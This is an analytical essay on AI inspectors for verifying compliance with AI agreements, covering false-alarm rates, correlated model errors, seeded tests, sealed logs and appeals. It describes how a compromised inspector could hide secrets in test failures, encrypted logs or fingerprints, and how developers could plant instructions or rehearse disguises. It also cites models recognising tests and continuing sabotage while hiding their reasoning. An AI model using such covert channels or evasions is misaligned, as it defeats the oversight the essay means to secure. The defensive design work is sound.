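An information barrier is also harder to influence through the item it inspects than an AI inspector is. A developer can plant instructions in the code that an AI inspector reads, but no instruction hidden in a warhead can make a gamma-ray detector show a green light. Physicists can also calculate how often a detector will err on a known source, whereas an AI inspector's error rate may change with the wording of a question or the style of the code.

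The chemical inspections are a closer parallel because they include a way to deal with a doubtful result. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on a series of steps, each revealing more, to establish whether a failed check came from cheating or a technical fault. Chemical inspectors can ask the plant for an explanation, open another library and then send samples to outside laboratories. Sending samples out would be the hardest step to copy for AI. A laboratory can test a few millilitres of a chemical without learning how the whole plant works, but a few pages of training code may contain the secret the developer wants to protect.

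## How a verdict without reasons can earn trust

Chemical inspectors treat a match as the start of an investigation, because most matches turn out to be harmless. The parties to an AI agreement would probably have to treat a reported breach the same way. When breaches are rare, even a fairly accurate inspector raises more false alarms than true ones.

Suppose that developers break a rule in 1% of cases. The AI inspector catches 90% of these breaches, but it also reports a breach in 5% of the cases where the developer has complied. (Nobody has measured these rates for a real inspector, so they are only an illustration.) In 10,000 cases, the inspector would give these verdicts:

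| | Verdict: breach | Verdict: compliant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real breaches | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Compliant cases | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only about 15% of the reported breaches (90 of 585) are real. A verdict of "compliant" is right 99.9% of the time, but someone who always gave that verdict without looking would be right 99% of the time.

Catching more breaches hardly helps. Even if the inspector caught all 100, only 17% of reported breaches would be real. Cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% instead would raise the figure to 48%.

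A second inspector would help more. Suppose the parties act only when two inspectors both report a breach, and their mistakes are independent. Both will report 81 of the 100 real breaches (90% of 90%) and about 25 of the 9,900 compliant cases (5% of 5%), so a joint report is right about 77% of the time. But the pair misses 19 breaches, compared with 10 for a single inspector.

### Inspectors that make the same mistakes

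The 77% depends on independence, and language models tend to be wrong together. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had answered each question, and Kohli counted the majority's answer as correct. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If *k* models have an average correlation of *r*, the panel is worth

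*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

independent votes. For Kohli's nine models, this comes to 2.2, and adding more models like them could never raise it above 1/*r*, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

The same correlation would badly weaken a pair of inspectors. If each raises false alarms in a fraction *p* of compliant cases, both will do so in a fraction *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*). With *p* at 5% and *r* at 0.39, that is 2.1%, compared with 0.25% if their errors were independent. The pair would jointly report about 209 compliant cases and 85 real breaches, so only 29% of joint reports would be right.

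Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree, so some of the models' "mistakes" are defensible readings. The figure may therefore be too pessimistic for clear rules, but a rule about what counts as readable reasoning is open to the same kind of disagreement.

Legal questions are closer to an inspector's work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4%. The parties might therefore do better to re-examine a case when a single model dissents than to let the majority overrule it, though they would have to re-examine cases more often.

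Even that fails when every model is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 providers 330 competition mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on the same 17. That was about 2.5 times as many shared failures as the correlations between pairs of models predicted. The parties can't work out from these correlations how often a whole panel will fail, so they would have to count shared failures directly, on cases where they know the answer.

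Two states that each bring a model also can't assume that models from different makers will make different mistakes. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), more accurate models share more of their mistakes. One Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed. The states should test how far their models' errors overlap before counting them as two opinions.

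### Seeded tests

A seeded test is a trial inspection of material whose correct verdict the parties already know. If the inspector misses a fraction *q* of breaches, its chance of catching all *n* is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*. An inspector that catches all *n* therefore has a miss rate below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 300 tests without a miss, the limit in Cankaya's table is 0.99%. One miss in 300 raises it to about 1.6%.

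The same rule applies to false alarms, but the parties need many more tests. In the earlier example, if the miss rate and the false-alarm rate were both 1%, only half of the reported breaches would be real. For 90% of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%. To show that, the parties would need about 3,000 compliant test cases without a false alarm.

These limits hold only if the tests resemble real cases. A state that plants breaches in made-up code doesn't learn how well the inspector reads real code. The developer could supply realistic examples, but it would have a reason to choose easy ones. Instead, the inspecting party could write the breaches, and a program both sides have agreed on could insert them into copies of the developer's real files inside the sealed environment, so that neither side sees the other's material.

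Seeded tests can also leak the developer's secrets. A compromised inspector that has just read the secrets could encode them by choosing which tests to get wrong, and 300 separate results can carry 300 bits. If the output filter releases only the number of misses, there are 301 possible outputs, which can carry about 8 bits.

The limits also assume that the inspector can't tell a test from a real inspection. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether records of conversations and coding sessions came from tests or from real use. Each model's score was how often it rated a random test as more test-like than a random real session, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and in each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

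Models may not consider whether they are being tested unless somebody asks, and Li and colleagues had to assume that they answered honestly. The evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers increased or decreased a model's awareness of tests. In some, safety-related behaviour changed, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. In another, adding or deleting remarks about being in a test had at most a small effect on the answers of open models.

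Evaluators still take the problem seriously. The UK AI Security Institute lists it as an important limitation of its results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model often remarked that it was being tested, which made the results unreliable.

Most of this research is about whether models misbehave, not whether they overlook things. An honest inspector might read more carefully when it recognises a test, in which case its miss rate would be higher in real inspections than in tests. The greater danger is that somebody trains an inspector to be accurate in tests and lenient otherwise.

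The parties can make tests harder to spot by keeping them rare. If real breaches make up 1% of cases, a batch in which half the files contain one is obviously a test. To hide 300 planted breaches at the 1% rate, they would need 30,000 records, which is feasible for an automated system. They could also ask a copy of the inspector to pick out the tests, and discard those it finds.

A model can recognise a test without mentioning this in its reasoning, but its internal state may show that it has. In all six models studied in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity could distinguish test prompts from real ones, though not perfectly. Inspecting parties could use this method only on a model whose weights they hold.

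### Three machines that must agree

Seeded tests measure the model, but somebody could tamper with the computer that runs it. Cankaya therefore wants three sets of computers, one from each side and one from a third party, to agree before a verdict leaves the room. Each set looks for breaches and also repeats the developer's computation to check whether the declared model produces the recorded output.

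Repeating the computation takes fast AI chips, which neither side can fully trust. Each party therefore uses a small, simple computer to control its chips. This computer gives the chips the inputs but withholds the developer's claimed output, so a rigged chip lacks the answer it would need to fake.

A missing or mismatched record counts against the developer, but Cankaya treats two other failures as open questions. If the repeated computation gives a different output, the developer may have made a false declaration or the equipment may be faulty, so the parties investigate. If the three sets disagree, nothing leaves the room and the disagreement triggers an investigation. Cankaya leaves negotiators to decide what an investigation involves.

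A blocked result must never count as a pass. Otherwise, when the other two sets of computers found a breach, the developer could still pass by having its own set disagree.

The value of an agreed verdict depends on what the three sets run. If they all run the same model, they can produce identical results, provided the developer has logged a few technical details of the original computation. Agreement then shows that nobody has tampered with just one or two of the sets. The verdict could still be wrong, because all three copies of the model would make the same mistake.

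Three different models would give better evidence, but they would often disagree. By a rough estimate, 17% of answers to the vague questions in Rowstron's test were odd. If three models each gave odd answers at that rate, independently, they would disagree on about 42% of yes/no questions. The parties could instead run one model on all three sets to detect tampering, and then a second model on all three to check the first model's judgement.

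### Sealed explanations

Even when all three machines report a breach, the developer may insist they are wrong. Somebody then needs to know the reasons for the verdict, which an inspector can record without releasing.

In Rowstron's design, the AI inspector logs the questions, the files it read, its decisions and its reasons for them. To prevent later changes, the software computes a fingerprint of each exchange together with the previous fingerprint, so altering one entry would change every fingerprint after it. The inspector and the developer's file agent both sign the fingerprints as they go. At the end, the inspector encrypts the log so that only the developer's key can open it, and gives each side a copy.

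This helps a developer that wants to defend itself in court. But the inspecting party holds a log that it can read only if the developer agrees, and a developer that has broken the rules won't. An agreement could count a refusal as a breach, but then a compliant developer would sometimes have to choose between a false accusation and the loss of a valuable method. The parties could give the key to someone else or divide it:

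| Who holds the key | Who can open the log | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | A guilty developer refuses |
| A neutral holder | The holder | One bribe or break-in exposes every log |
| Both sides, half each | Both together | A guilty developer can still refuse |
| Both sides and a neutral holder, one share each | Any two of the three | A neutral holder who favours the inspecting party can help it read everything |

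In two-out-of-three sharing, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each of the three holders gets one point on the line. A line through any one point can have any slope, so a single holder learns nothing about the key. Any two holders can combine their points to work out the line and find the key.

This is probably the best choice for rival states, because neither the developer nor the neutral holder can act alone. The parties could also agree to open a log only inside the sealed environment. A second AI inspector could then read the log and answer one agreed question, such as whether the first inspector had mistaken a compressed file for a model's reasoning.

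Handing the encrypted log to the inspecting party creates a leak that Rowstron's 80-bit cap doesn't cover. Encrypted text looks random, so a compromised inspector could encrypt the log with a key that the inspecting party knows, and nobody could tell by looking at it. Even if the log were encrypted honestly, the inspecting party could store it for decades in the hope of breaking the encryption. It would be safer to keep the log in the developer's building and give the inspecting party only a cryptographic fingerprint of it.

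A compromised inspector could hide a message even in the fingerprint, by rewording its log until the fingerprint began with 20 bits of its choice. This would take about a million attempts. The developer can prevent it by adding a long random number after the inspector has finished the log, so that the fingerprint covers both. The inspector then can't predict the fingerprint, and the developer still can't change the log afterwards.

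The log should include the inspector's full chain of thought as well as its final explanation, because a log with only the explanation could hide a conflict between the two. The UK AI Security Institute found similar conflicts in cases where models continued sabotage they had reasoned about earlier in a task. The reasoning of Anthropic's Mythos Preview conflicted with what it presented to users in 65% of these cases, compared with 5% to 8% for two other Anthropic models.

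Sealed logs can also build trust before any dispute. If a neutral reader opens one log in 50, picked at random, the parties will learn whether the inspector's reasoning is generally sound. The developer has to accept that one outsider will sometimes read its secrets.

### Appeals inside the sealed environment

Nobody has to open the log if the developer can refute an adverse verdict another way. The parties could handle appeals with a jointly signed plan like the one in *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*. The plan would specify what evidence the developer may submit, the exact prompt for judging it, and the possible results.

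Suppose the inspector reports that a model has been reasoning in raw numbers, when in fact a logging tool wrote the servers' temperature readings into the wrong column. The developer could submit a corrected file, and software could confirm that only the column had changed before the inspector checked it again. Or the developer could propose a second question: do these numbers match the data centre's temperature records for the same hours? The evidence stays inside the sealed environment, and the inspecting party learns only whether the appeal succeeded.

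Such appeals can correct simple mistakes, because a wrongly accused developer can usually find evidence that explains the alarm, while a guilty one can't. They can fail if an honest developer has deleted its temperature records or a dishonest one has forged them. An appeal also can't settle a disagreement between the two sides about what "readable" means, because there is no hidden fact to find.

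Appeals could still make a bare verdict much more believable. Suppose they overturn 90% of false alarms but also 5% of correct reports. Of the 585 reported breaches in the first example, about 135 would stand, and 63% of those would be real. The gain would be smaller if the model that judged the appeal repeated the original mistake.

A guilty developer could also keep appealing until an appeal succeeded. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of producing at least one success. One defence is for the software to record every appeal, successful or not, in a public ledger from which nobody can remove entries. An honest developer's record would show an occasional correction accepted on the first attempt, while a developer that kept trying different appeals would accumulate a long series of rejections.

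The ledger could also label each successful appeal with one of eight agreed descriptions. Each label would carry three bits, and readers would learn almost as much from it as from a short description written by the model inside the sealed environment. Letting the model write its own descriptions would reopen the text channel that verdicts are meant to close. For example, "Fixed a mislabelled log file." has 29 characters, and with 93 possible characters in each position, a message of that length can carry about 190 bits. That is more than twice the cap on a session of 40 verdicts.

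Appeals can correct false alarms, but they can't reveal that a developer has disconnected the inspector from some of its systems. A human auditor still needs to return to check for that, preferably without notice. If each week has a one in 13 chance of a visit (four visits a year on average), there is an 88% chance of at least one visit during a six-month disconnection. The auditor can also look for new activities that the existing questions don't cover. Two rival states would need an auditor both could accept.

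### Open and closed inspector models

If the inspector's weights are open, both sides can test it, examine its internals and confirm that they are running the same model. But the developer can also practise on its own copy, rewriting forbidden training code until the inspector passes it. Suppose the inspector misses 1% of breaches, about the lowest rate that 300 seeded tests can support. If each disguise has an independent 1% chance of working, a developer that tries 300 different ones has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, which it can then use every time.

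If the inspecting party supplies a closed model, the developer can't practise against it, but also can't examine it for hidden triggers that make it send signals through false alarms.

The parties could get some of the benefits of both in several ways:

- **A random choice of model.** The plan can name five open models, and the software can pick one by lot when the inspection starts. A disguise that fools three of them still fails 40% of the time. The protection is weaker if the models share their blind spots.
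- **Secret detectors.** Each side can add its own program that looks for planted instructions, without showing it to the other. The developer can't rehearse against a detector it has never seen. The program needs read-only access and an output of one bit, and its alarms have to count towards the cap on leaks.
- **Delayed release.** The inspecting party can publish a fingerprint of a closed model now and its weights a year later. The developer can then check whether the model had a hidden trigger, though it may also learn the weaknesses of the model's successor.

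Cankaya's design adds a defence by requiring the developer to keep its records while the inspecting party keeps fingerprints of them. A newer inspector can recheck old records, so a disguise would also have to fool models that don't exist yet. The risk of being discovered later should discourage a developer that wants to stay hidden.

Two rival states would probably do best with open models and a secret detector from each side. The developer would refuse to rely on a closed model from its rival, and the detectors would make rehearsal much less reliable. A regulator has less reason than a rival state to steal a developer's methods, so the developer might accept a closed model from it, and the regulator would gain more from keeping the model secret.

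### From verdict to human inspection

Some reports of a breach will survive an appeal, and the parties then need more than a verdict. The escalating steps that Cankaya calls for might look like this:

| Step | Who can trigger it | What the inspecting party can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Nobody: it follows an agreed schedule | Up to 2 bits |
| Appeal | The developer | 1 bit for each appeal |
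| Fixed form | Nobody: it follows a failed appeal | Up to 18.6 bits |
| Second inspector reads the sealed log | Any two of the three key holders | Up to 2 bits |
| Human inspection | The inspecting party, a limited number of times a year, or the developer | No calculable limit |

The form comes before the human inspection because it names the rule and the record, so the visitor needs to see only a small part of the developer's files. It also gives the developer a specific claim to answer.

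The most contentious question is who may trigger the last step. If the developer must consent, a guilty developer will refuse. If the inspecting party can demand a visit whenever it likes, it will be tempted to use visits for spying. An automatic trigger isn't neutral either, because an inspecting party that supplied the model could build in false alarms. A yearly limit on visits restrains the inspecting party without giving the developer a veto.

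The limit has to allow for honest mistakes. A developer that follows the rules and receives one verdict a week would face 2.6 false alarms a year at the 5% rate. If appeals cleared 90% of them, about one false alarm every four years would lead to a visit. Without appeals, the developer could expect two or three visits a year, close to the three that Khrushchev offered in 1963.

A developer could also ask for a visit to clear its name quickly. But if honest developers regularly did so, refusing a visit would begin to look like an admission of guilt. Developers with valuable secrets would then feel pressure to give up protections that the agreement was supposed to guarantee.

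The visitor could be an expert from a neutral country who reads the record on the developer's premises and reports only whether there was a breach. The inspecting state would again get a verdict without reasons, but from someone whose expertise and independence it had already approved. If it still doubted the answer, it might demand to send its own expert, and the developer would then have to decide whether the agreement was worth revealing the secrets in that record.

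Each visit that settles a case also turns it into a test of the AI inspector, which could not have recognised it as a test because the inspection was real. These cases help the parties measure false alarms but reveal little about misses, because nobody visits after a verdict of "compliant". At the rates in the first example, sending the neutral expert to 30 randomly chosen "compliant" cases would have only about a 3% chance of finding a missed breach, so the parties would still need to plant breaches of their own.
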